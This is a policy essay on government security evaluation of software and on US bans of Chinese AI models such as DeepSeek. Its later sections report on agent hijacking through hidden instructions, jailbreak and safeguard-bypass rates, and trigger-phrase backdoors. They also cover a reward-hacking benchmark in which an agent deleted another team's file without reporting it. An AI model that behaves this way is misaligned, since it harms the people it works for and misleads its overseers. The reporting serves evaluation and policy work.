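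*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes how the evaluation process became slow and contentious. Steven Lipner had reviewed the Orange Book before publication and later led Microsoft's secure-development programme. The people who wrote the criteria had worked together for years and shared an understanding of the terms, but the evaluators had to decide what phrases such as "named objects" covered. The evaluators also asked for extensive design documents even at C2, where the Orange Book required little. Vendors produced these documents to satisfy the evaluators, and their own developers did not work from them.

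By 1990, seven years after publication, vendors had completed only 12 evaluations at C2 and very few above it. The government had hoped companies would start at C2 and work up, but hardly anyone wanted the more secure products. The computer maker Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security evaluation in 1990 for lack of a market.

Officials had meanwhile turned to creating demand for systems at the lower C2 level. A 1987 policy, with the slogan "C2 by '92", required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems by 1992. Most large vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated, so an agency could hardly buy a commercial system without a C2 rating. Completed evaluations at all levels rose from four in 1991 to 17 in 1994. In Lipner's account, the mandate largely worked, but the rating it required turned out to be worth little. He does not blame weak enforcement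 for the Orange Book's decline.

Each rating applied only to a particular version and configuration. Microsoft's competitor Novell argued in the 1990s that a Windows NT computer no longer met the standard once its owner installed a network card, because the evaluators had tested the system without one. Ratings also did not automatically cover new versions. The Center eventually let trained vendor employees review changes and carry a rating forward, which saved time but gave the vendor more control over the evidence.

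### Common Criteria

Other countries had set up their own evaluation schemes, so a company might need separate approvals in the United States and Europe. In 1999 these governments agreed on a shared replacement called Common Criteria. By 2015, 17 countries were carrying out evaluations and nine more accepted the results. Commercial laboratories usually do the testing under government supervision, and the vendor pays them. A certificate covers a specific version of a product. The vendor can have it extended to a minor update by explaining what changed, but a major change requires a new evaluation.

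The early evaluations kept many of the Orange Book's requirements, including extensive design documents. In the late 1990s, independent researchers began publishing security flaws in commercial software, and it became clear that evaluated products withstood attacks no better than others. This finding, reported in Lipner's history, suggests that the outside evaluators, though careful, had measured the wrong things.

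The member governments eventually decided that the detailed examinations brought no benefit and moved to narrower evaluations, which specify the security features a product must have and how to test them. In 2014 the US scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost. Narrow tests are faster and easier to repeat, but a product can pass them and still have a serious flaw in something they don't cover.

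Lipner thought the Orange Book had done more harm than good. It raised vendors' awareness of security and set a precedent for government evaluation of commercial products, but it also diverted researchers to features that customers never used. Government buyers were too small a part of the market to change how companies built their products.

### Signed promises in US defence contracts

The Pentagon has also used contracts to regulate how its suppliers protect information. A clause in the defence purchasing rules, DFARS 252.204-7012, gave contractors that held sensitive but unclassified defence information until the end of 2017 to meet 110 security requirements. The requirements came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. Contractors also had to report cyber incidents within 72 hours and pass the clause on to subcontractors that handled such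 information. Contractors agreed to these terms by signing the contract, and nobody routinely checked whether they complied.

In July 2019 the Defense Department's inspector general reported that contractors did not consistently meet the requirements. Some did not enforce strong passwords or multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. From late 2020 the Pentagon made contractors score their own compliance on a scale from −203 to 110 and submit the result to a government database.

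A score gave buyers more precise information than a signature, but it could still be wrong. MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that the real figure was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the database until June 2023, after the government had subpoenaed it. In 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the case, according to the Justice Department.

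The Pentagon's remedy is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it announced in 2019 and began adding to contracts in November 2025. Companies that hold only basic contract information still assess themselves every year. Many that hold more sensitive information must hire an accredited outside assessor every three years, and an executive must confirm each year that the company still complies. Government assessors examine the most sensitive cases. Under the rule's timetable, outside assessment is a normal condition of many new contracts from 10 November 2026.

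A CMMC certificate remains valid after ordinary changes, such as adding computers to the contractor's existing network. Merging with another company or redesigning the network requires a new assessment. Ordinary changes don't affect the certificate because CMMC evaluates the contractor's own systems and not the products it sells, so a company can hold a valid certificate and still deliver unsafe software.

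### The federal software form

A separate rule covered how suppliers develop software for both civilian and military agencies. A 2021 executive order led NIST to publish a list of good practices called the Secure Software Development Framework (Davis Wright Tremaine, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach*, 2026). OMB, the White House budget office, then told agencies to have each software producer sign a statement that it followed selected practices from the framework. The government approved a standard form for these statements in March 2024.

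The form required no test of the finished product. It described the supplier's practices, so a new release did not void it, and the supplier promised to tell agencies if it stopped following them. Signing required little of a company that already followed the practices. Without an investigation, the government could do little to identify a company that signed but did not follow them.

OMB withdrew the requirement on 23 January 2026. It called the process "unproven and burdensome" and said it had diverted agencies from setting requirements suited to their own needs, according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) notes that agencies may still use the form but no longer have to.

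Lipner (2026), in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, disagreed about the burden. By then he was head of SAFECode, an industry group for software security, and he complained mainly that the form covered only part of NIST's framework. He valued having one statement that was valid for the whole government. He warned that if each agency now writes its own requirements, suppliers will spend time on paperwork that they could have spent making their software more secure. Neither side offered evidence of whether products became safer while the form was compulsory.

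### Evaluating models that change every few months

An AI developer may release a new model every few months and change the filters or instructions around it even more often. On the British centre's two-year cycle, a model could be obsolete before its turn came. Buyers of AI would need tests they can repeat quickly, which favours the later Common Criteria approach of fixed tests for specific features. A benefits agency could run the same thousand sample letters through each new version before its staff used it. Developers might train their models to pass a known test, so the agency would have to keep some letters secret and replace them regularly.

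The British check that inspected code matched installed software would also be useful for AI models. With an open-weight model, a buyer can compute a digital fingerprint of the tested file and compare it with the file on its own machines. It cannot do this when the model runs on the supplier's servers, so the contract would have to fix the version or require notice of every change, including changes to the filters. Huawei's five base-station versions show that two customers with the same product name may not have the same product.

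Reading the code is less promising, because a model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical parameters that an inspector cannot check line by line for mistakes. Access to a developer's internal records could still help. The British inspectors could use Huawei's internal database of defects and track the repairs. GCHQ told the Intelligence and Security Committee that companies almost never give outsiders such access. For an AI model, the equivalent records would cover training, failed safety tests and incidents, and would help a buyer find problems that its own tests had missed.

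Evaluators of ordinary software can sometimes approve a small update without repeating the whole examination. That would be riskier for AI, because brief extra training can change a model's behaviour in areas the developer did not mean to affect. A small update to a model may therefore need as much retesting as a large one.

Checks on how a company works stay valid longer than tests of any one model, but they need some product testing to back them up. Huawei had secure coding guidelines that its developers did not follow, and inspectors discovered this only by examining the code. An assessor of an AI developer could likewise confirm that the company has a rule for testing models before release, then pick a recent release and ask for its test results.

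Someone also has to pay for repeated evaluation. Huawei accepted the cost of the British centre partly because it wanted to prove itself to other governments. Vendors sought C2 ratings when federal customers required them. An AI developer would have more reason to pay for a thorough evaluation if many buyers accepted the same result. Lipner thought international cooperation on evaluation was the part of the Orange Book's legacy that might yet justify the effort.

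## Bans on Chinese AI models

In January 2025 DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, released a model that rivalled leading American systems and cost far less to use. People could use it through DeepSeek's app or website, which send what the user types to the company's servers. They could also download the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run it without DeepSeek's involvement. Governments began restricting DeepSeek within weeks, mostly by keeping the app off official devices. A US federal order published in October 2026 also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology, which are much harder to find than the app.

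### Bans on official devices

In January 2025, Italy's data-protection authority issued an order against the DeepSeek app that protected the general public as well as civil servants. Taiwan and Australia soon barred DeepSeek from government systems. South Korea restricted it on government computers in February because of its data collection and the risk of leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

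In the United States, state executive branches led the response to DeepSeek in Texas, New York and Virginia. Legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills that would keep DeepSeek and other Chinese models off state devices, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025).

Virginia's governor signed *EO 46* on 11 February 2025. The order bans state employees and contractors from using DeepSeek's applications on equipment that the state owns or leases, and bans everyone from using them over the state's wireless networks. It gave staff until the next day to delete the app. The order covers applications that DeepSeek itself developed, so a Virginia agency could apparently still buy an American company's program that runs on DeepSeek's weights.

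The governor did cite some safety evidence. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Executive Order 46 banning the use of DeepSeek AI* lists studies that found DeepSeek sent unencrypted data, failed to block harmful prompts, and was easy to jailbreak (trick into ignoring its restrictions). But the order bans a specific developer, so state staff could still use an American chatbot with the same weaknesses.

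### Federal laws and bills

Some federal agencies, including the Commerce Department, blocked DeepSeek on their own initiative. Congress then added restrictions to the defence act for 2026, which it passed in December 2025. One provision bars the DeepSeek application and any successor from the intelligence agencies' national security systems. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, the Director of National Intelligence must write standards for removing the software, which also apply to systems that contractors run for those agencies. The provision allows exceptions for national security and research if the agency takes steps to reduce the risk.

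Section 1532 of the same act applies to the Pentagon and is broader. It covers AI developed by DeepSeek or its backer, the Chinese investment firm High Flyer, and bars contractors from using that AI in their Pentagon work.

The No Adversarial AI Act would replace bans on individual companies with a ban based on country of origin. Members of both parties introduced it in both chambers of Congress in June 2025. It would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI developed in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, according to The Star's *China-tied AI tools like DeepSeek face US federal ban over ‘threat’* (2025). The Federal Acquisition Security Council, which recommends exclusion orders, would publish a list of banned models and update it every 180 days, according to EcomCrew's *Bipartisan Bill Would Permanently Bar Chinese AI From U.S. Federal Agencies*. SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims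 to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies* mentions exceptions for research and counterterrorism.

With a public list, agencies and suppliers would know which names to look for. The list would be less useful against renamed models, and new models could appear and spread between updates.

A narrower Senate bill, S. 765, would order agencies to remove only DeepSeek's app and its successors. The White House budget office would have 60 days to write the removal standards, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027.

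The government has also used a trade blacklist, the Commerce Department's Entity List, though not yet against DeepSeek. The list restricts what Americans may export to a company but does not ban the use of its products. An interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek to the list in 2025. The administration then held back that listing and more than 100 others to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to the Reuters report in Aaj News' *US delays blacklisting DeepSeek, over 100 Chinese firms* (2026). Whether a government restricts a supplier can therefore depend on its relations with the supplier's country, even if its opinion of the product has not changed.

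### The federal order against DeepSeek

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) excluded DeepSeek under FASCSA, the 2018 supply-chain law, after the Federal Acquisition Security Council recommended it. Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued the decision as Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01. DHS published the order in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 20 October 2026, months after it took effect. According to Bot Mutiny, the original release date printed on the order is 24 July. *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) dates Mullin's letter to 26 June.

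The order applies to 102 civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The agencies must stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates, keep them off approved product lists and online marketplaces, and remove DeepSeek products from their own systems. The order does not cover national security systems, and private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek.

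Mullin gave agencies much less time than the 2017 Kaspersky directive did. He told them to remove DeepSeek immediately or request an exception, for instance because removal would harm a critical function. CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, decides each request in writing. Mullin also encouraged agencies to monitor their network traffic until the removal is complete and flag unusual activity.

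The deadline for these requests is unclear. According to Bot Mutiny, agencies must apply within 60 days of the order's issuance. Counted from 24 July, that period ended on 22 September, four weeks before DHS published the order. Johnson instead describes a requirement to apply 60 days in advance.

The order also binds contractors through the standard FASCSA clause, as the law firm PilieroMazza explains in *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*. A programmer would break the rule by using DeepSeek to write code for a civilian agency, but could use it on a private client's project. The clause applies to orders that appear in SAM.gov or in the invitation to bid, so the date DHS posted the order on SAM.gov matters more to a contractor than the date on Mullin's letter.

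### What "developed using DeepSeek implementations" could mean

The order covers other companies' products. Bot Mutiny quotes the notice as including "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", but its detailed account does not define the phrase.

The phrase "developed using" clearly covers a product that runs a DeepSeek model. It probably also covers one that runs a modified copy, since the maker started from DeepSeek's weights. The phrase is harder to apply to products that contain no DeepSeek model. A company may have used DeepSeek's chatbot to write part of an accounting program, or trained its own model on text that DeepSeek generated. Other AI developers use training methods and software tools that DeepSeek has published. Someone could describe any of the resulting products as "developed using" DeepSeek.

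A contractor that assumes the DHS order covers only products containing DeepSeek's weights, or a modified version of them, may wrongly tell the government that it complies. If it reads the order more broadly, it must ask its suppliers how they wrote their code and where their training data came from, and many suppliers will not know. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, called third-party implementations a major tracking challenge. DHS could make the order much easier to follow by stating which reading is correct.

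### The evidence DHS gave

Most of Mullin's published reasons concern DeepSeek's own service. He wrote that its servers are in China, where the law gives the government's cyber and intelligence services broad access to private companies' infrastructure. DeepSeek collects personal information when users create accounts and may track their devices. Sensitive information that federal employees or suppliers typed into the app could end up in China and help Chinese intelligence. The order also cites security research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

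DHS's only statement about the weights was that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", which does not claim that any were found. The department may have stronger unpublished evidence, because the council sent it supporting material with the recommendation. The order bans both the app and copies of the weights on an agency's own server, although the published evidence is strong against the app and weak against such copies.

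The flaws in the app may still help DHS defend a FASCSA order in court, because foreign ownership alone cannot justify one. The department can also point to the location of the servers and to Chinese law.

The order names no other Chinese AI developer. An agency that removes a DeepSeek model could replace it with one from Alibaba or Moonshot AI without violating the order, although Chinese law applies to those companies too. Johnson also observed that some of Mullin's concerns about privacy and data collection could apply to American models.

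According to ChinaTechNews, no public record shows that federal agencies used DeepSeek in operational systems before the order. The order may therefore have affected contractors and their suppliers more than the agencies' own staff. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security too far and promised to protect Chinese companies' interests.

### The House investigation

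In July 2026, Engadget relayed a CNBC report that the government wanted to restrict companies' use of Chinese AI (Cooper, 2026). Two House committees had been investigating that use since April. Their Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, announced the results on 20 November in the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026).

The committees received classified briefings, as well as documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They concluded that companies across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models, but much of this use is hard to track. Companies chose these models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as capable as the best systems. The committees acknowledged that the United States had no open-weight alternative that matched them on price and performance.

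The chairmen saw the low prices as a deliberate strategy. In the report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, they wrote that state funds support Chinese developers through heavy losses, and that the companies are now starting to charge. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company that has already downloaded a model could keep running it, but might have to pay for the next version or do without it.

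Moolenaar and Garbarino compared this with the cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment that rural carriers kept buying despite an early warning. The chairmen thought AI models would be harder to trace, because a company can adapt a model, rename it and put it into other products.

AI models are often easier to replace than Huawei equipment, so the comparison is weaker on this point. Removing Huawei equipment meant sending crews to rural towers with new radios. A software company can often switch its product to a different model without replacing any hardware, although it must then retest everything that depended on the old model. The chairmen estimated that replacing models and their derivatives could take months, whereas the rural carriers needed years.

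According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (The Record, November 2026), the report recommends barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. It also calls for investment in American open models. These recommendations have no legal force. The effect of a contract ban would depend on whether Congress copied FASCSA, which covers only work on the contract, or the ban on contractors' use of Huawei equipment, which covers their whole business. If Congress copied the Huawei ban, a delivery company that used a Chinese model to answer customers' complaints could lose the right to sell to the government.

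### The September advisory on copied models

The committees relied partly on a joint advisory of 8 September 2026, in which the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese AI companies of "malicious distillation". Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it picks up some of the other's abilities. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process, from leading American models since at least late 2024. They thought the Chinese government probably knew. Gonzalez (2026) noted in *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies* that American companies had long made similar accusations.

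The House report adds that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which hide where a request comes from. If that is true, Congress may have good reason to punish the developers or refuse them public money. But the accusation is about how they made their models, so an agency would need other evidence to judge whether a model will leak a claimant's records. DHS did not cite the advisory in its order.

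The committees also argued more directly that the models are dangerous. An American developer reported in September that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company on the Entity List, could build complete cyberattack tools by itself. The developer rated the model about as capable as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Users can strip the safeguards from such a model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The chairmen pointed to attacks on several South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

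Purchasing rules can do little to stop criminals from using Chinese models in attacks. The attacker could use DeepSeek against the banks whether or not the banks had bought it, and criminals can download the same weights whatever a government allows its own staff to use. Banks need better defences against such attacks even if they never run a Chinese model.

The committees also warned that Chinese models may differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. The House Intelligence Committee gave a similar reason in 2012 for doubting that outside testing could clear Huawei's equipment. If the warning is right, a Chinese developer could not regain access by passing the usual tests, and someone would first have to design better ones. But tests could also miss hidden behaviour in an American model, so the argument supports better testing of every supplier as well as special caution about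 China.

### The defence of open weights

On 2 December 2026 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models. The group argued that these models' benefits, including lower AI costs, reach companies in every sector (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). This position also serves its members' commercial interests, since they would have to trace and replace any banned models in their products.

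Parts of the US government have also defended open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on technology policy, concluded in July 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring the risks. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to release open models. Neither the agency nor the White House was defending Chinese models in particular.

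A buyer that downloads a model can keep its data on its own computers and keep using a version it has tested. Nobody can withdraw or change that copy, or raise its price. The House committees accepted much of this, since they wanted Americans to build open models too. They disagree with the defenders mainly about what should happen before competitive American models exist. A ban before then would raise some companies' costs and push others towards closed services, where they would have less control. Waiting would let Chinese models spread into more products, making any later ban more expensive.

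### Following one model into a product

Suppose a startup in Ohio wants to sell software that drafts letters for benefits offices. It downloads a DeepSeek model from a public website. The site shows the developer's name, the licence and the files, so the model's origin is obvious at this point. The startup can also check that the files match DeepSeek's release exactly by comparing their digital fingerprints.

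Next, the startup fine-tunes the model, training it further on several thousand benefits letters. This changes the weights, so the fingerprint no longer matches and a simple search for known files would miss the model, even though nearly everything it can do still comes from DeepSeek. An expert with both sets of weights could usually recognise the copy by comparing them, because light fine-tuning changes most weights only a little. Heavier training or deliberate disguise would make that harder.

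A startup can give a Chinese model a new name and rewrite its description. DeepSeek released several of its main models under the MIT licence, which allows this. Perplexity, an American AI search company, did it openly in February 2025, when it retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to remove Chinese censorship and released the result as R1 1776. Another company could leave DeepSeek out of its marketing. The licence requires a copyright notice to accompany copies of the model, but a customer who only uses the model over the internet never receives a copy, so the company need not show them the notice.

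Finally, a large American contractor builds the startup's service into the case-management system it sells to a federal benefits agency. The agency sees only a button that drafts a letter. Its purchasing staff can check the contractor's ownership and perhaps the startup's address in Ohio, but neither shows that the model came from Hangzhou. The contractor itself may know the model only by its new name.

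Asking the model who made it would not settle the question, because the startup can train it to give any answer. Models also get this wrong without being trained to. DeepSeek's V3, for example, sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT after its release in December 2024. An investigator could check for distinctive patterns in the model's answers, such as how it responds on subjects that China censors, but the startup may have trained those away. Two models could also give similar answers because they learned from the same text.

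When the DeepSeek order appears, the contractor need only check the information it already has, so it might find nothing and honestly report that it complies. It would learn more only if it asked the startup which base model it used and the startup told the truth. The agency could write that question into the contract before buying, and a false answer might then expose the startup or the contractor to penalties for defrauding the government.

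### Where the data goes

If a caseworker at the benefits agency pasted a claimant's medical history into DeepSeek's own app, the text would go to servers in China, where the authorities could demand it. Mullin described this risk more fully than any other. In the Ohio example, the same text would go to the startup's servers or to those of the American cloud company the startup rents from. DeepSeek would receive nothing unless someone had built a connection to it. The agency could also bypass the startup by running the weights on its own machines.

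Running a model locally also removes the danger of later interference, which was central to the US case against Kaspersky, but the model could still contain something harmful built in beforehand. A developer could train a model to write insecure code when a request contains a certain phrase. DHS's worry about malware is also plausible, because some older file formats for weights can carry program code that runs when someone opens the file. Newer formats that store only numbers avoid this problem, but users still cannot tell from the file how the model will behave.

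The agency must also consider what it allows the model to do. If the model can only draft text for a caseworker to read, it has few ways to send data out by itself. If it has access to email or the web, it could send data out even when it runs on a server in Washington, because of hidden training or an ordinary mistake. The agency can limit that danger by blocking outgoing connections, which also protects it against faulty American models.

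A rule that distinguished between hosted and local use would ban DeepSeek's hosted service for sensitive work and set conditions for local copies, such as testing, a safe file format and no open internet connection. The DHS order deals with such cases only through exceptions. A total ban is simpler to explain, and agencies don't have to judge whether each setup is safe. But it treats safer and riskier ways of running a model the same.

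### What an inventory of models would add

The House report groups some of its recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running". Some software suppliers already give customers a list of a program's components, known as a software bill of materials. A similar list for AI would record the base model, its version and developer, who fine-tuned it, where it runs and the fingerprint of the file in use. Two common formats for software inventories, CycloneDX and SPDX, have fields for AI models.

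With such a list, the benefits agency could search for "DeepSeek" on the day an order appeared, find the drafting tool and decide whether to remove it or seek an exception. Otherwise, it would have to write to every supplier and wait for each to ask its own suppliers. The list would be equally useful for safety. If researchers found that a particular American base model leaked personal data, the agency could find every product built on it.

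An inventory can be wrong even when the contractor fills it in honestly, because the startup may have given the contractor a false answer. The agency could check some entries by having a laboratory compare a supplier's weights with those of well-known models, and the laboratory could keep the supplier's weights confidential. The fingerprint would then show whether the startup had changed the file since the check, but if the model is hosted remotely, someone would have to inspect the startup's servers.

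Distillation would be harder to record. A developer in California could train a model from scratch on millions of passages written by a DeepSeek model, some of them collected unknowingly from public websites, and still truthfully name itself as the maker of the base model. If DHS considers that model to be "developed using DeepSeek implementations", suppliers would also have to list the sources of their training data, and few could do so completely.

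## Whether a model's country of origin predicts its safety

Rules that ban Chinese models treat the developer's country as a guide to how safe a model is. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, has tested several Chinese models and found serious weaknesses, but these varied from model to model. Independent tests in December 2026 found very wide differences among American models too.

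### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, and concluded that the DeepSeek models did worse than the American ones on performance, cost and security.

One of CAISI's security tests measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads while carrying out a task by itself. If an agent sorts a benefits office's mail, for example, a claimant's letter might contain a hidden instruction to forward other people's files. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on the American frontier models. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware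 and gave away login credentials.

CAISI also found that, under a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

CAISI's next evaluations mostly measured ability. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025, was then the most capable Chinese model but still behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Lower ability may mean that a model writes worse letters for a benefits office, but it does not make the model easier to hijack.

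GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai), did much better than DeepSeek had. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI put the model in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents. It tried 31 publicly available hijacking attacks and used the most effective one for each combination of four malicious tasks and three hiding places. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then had an automated system devise new attacks. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones.

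GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were uneven. It refused most of 30 malicious cybersecurity requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused any of 10 tasks that involved building a working attack from a known software flaw, because nothing in those tasks was openly malicious. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. Zhipu, the developer, had published no results on hijacking or safeguards, so a buyer who relied on the company would have had no evidence on either.

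### Cyber capability

CAISI used ExploitBench to measure how well each model could attack software. The test contains 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, and a model scores points for each stage of a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 38% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) likewise found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as an Anthropic model from four months earlier.

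These scores are hard to use in a purchasing rule because a model with a higher score is both more useful to defenders and more dangerous if misused. On capability alone, the American models were the bigger threat. Their developers relied on safeguards, and in some cases on restricted release, to prevent misuse.

Chinese models have since become more capable. In CAISI's July evaluation, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. Kimi K3 also completed an attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The network had no active defenders, so the result applies mainly to small, poorly protected organisations. In September CAISI called Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet on cyber tasks.

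Anthropic ran its own test of the safeguards on Zhipu's GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts and never worked against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so it has a commercial interest in this result, although anyone can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the test.

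### Limits of the CAISI comparisons

All the American models in the 2025 comparison came from OpenAI and Anthropic, as did the American models CAISI listed for its 2026 security and safeguard tests. The results therefore compare Chinese models with those of only two American companies. CAISI's published comparisons would look different if it had included xAI's Grok or one of Nvidia's open models.

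CAISI also tested the American models with all their usual protections, including separate filters that block dangerous requests. It ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights without extra filters, because that is how a buyer would get them. This is a reasonable comparison of the products as delivered, but it is weaker evidence about the models themselves, since a buyer could put its own filters around GLM-5.2. Anyone with the weights can also remove a model's trained refusals, so safeguard scores for open-weight models measure only how easily someone could misuse them through prompts.

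CAISI did not use the developers' own online services in its GLM-5.2 evaluation, so the results cannot confirm or refute concerns, like those of DHS, about data on servers in China.

Some of the tests were small. With 30 malicious requests, answering one more changes a model's score by more than three percentage points. CAISI ran the automated hijacking test five times, using the same malicious task and hiding place each time. Tests this small can reveal a gap as large as 94% against 8%, but they cannot reliably rank two models with similar scores.

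The White House had told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and its 2025 evaluation found that three DeepSeek models had worse security than the American models tested alongside them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went further than the evaluation supported when he announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Nine months later, CAISI called GLM-5.2's performance on security and safeguards "mixed", which suggests that its evaluators were willing to report results that didn't fit Lutnick's claim.

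### Insecure code and politically sensitive prompts

CrowdStrike, an American security company, looked for a danger more closely tied to China. In November 2025 it reported on code that DeepSeek's R1 had written in response to thousands of requests, some of which included political details irrelevant to the programming task. R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time without such details, and 27% of the time when CrowdStrike said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also refused 45% of requests for code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

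CrowdStrike used the downloadable weights, so a filter on DeepSeek's servers could not have caused the difference. The company suggested that DeepSeek had trained R1 to follow Chinese censorship rules and that the insecure code was an accidental side effect. Chinese regulations require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so every developer that serves the Chinese public has a reason to train its models similarly.

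The experiment shows a link between certain words and worse code, but not what caused it. For instance, R1 might have learned from poor code that happened to appear near those words. CrowdStrike tested a model from January 2025 that DeepSeek has since replaced, so a buyer would need to repeat the test on the version it planned to use.

The effect was also smaller than R1's baseline rate of vulnerable code. About 19 in 100 programs would be vulnerable without any mention of Tibet, and about 27 with it. An agency whose prompts mentioned only housing benefits would still have to find and fix those 19. Ordinary code review would also catch many of the additional flaws, whatever their cause.

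### The spread among American models

On 1 December 2026, the American company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its AI safety tests. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, which means cheating to appear successful without doing the task as intended. In one scenario, someone asks an agent to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. An agent cheated by deleting a large file that another team was still using, and did not report doing so.

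In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes how Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeated each variant five times. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged across the scenarios. Gray Swan has published scores for 20 models. The last column below shows how many cases of cheating each rate would produce in 10,000 comparable runs.

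| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating | Cases in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | 80 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | 410 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% | 800 |
| Four open-weight models | Several, including Chinese companies | 16.6–44.1% | 1,660–4,410 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% | 5,090 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% | 6,280 |

A rule that requires only an American developer would admit GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, even though Gemini cheated almost 80 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. The order of the best models is uncertain because the margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated 4.1% of the time, but its true rate in these scenarios could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance cannot explain the gap between the best models and Grok.

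InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that the Chinese models in the cheating test, from Zhipu and Moonshot AI, cheated far more than the best American models but less than Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. An agency with an American-only rule could therefore reject a Chinese model and buy an American one that cheated more. The article does not mention a DeepSeek model.

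A company's name doesn't reliably predict a model's safety either, so a buyer has to look up the exact version. Google made both Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than three times the rate of its successor.

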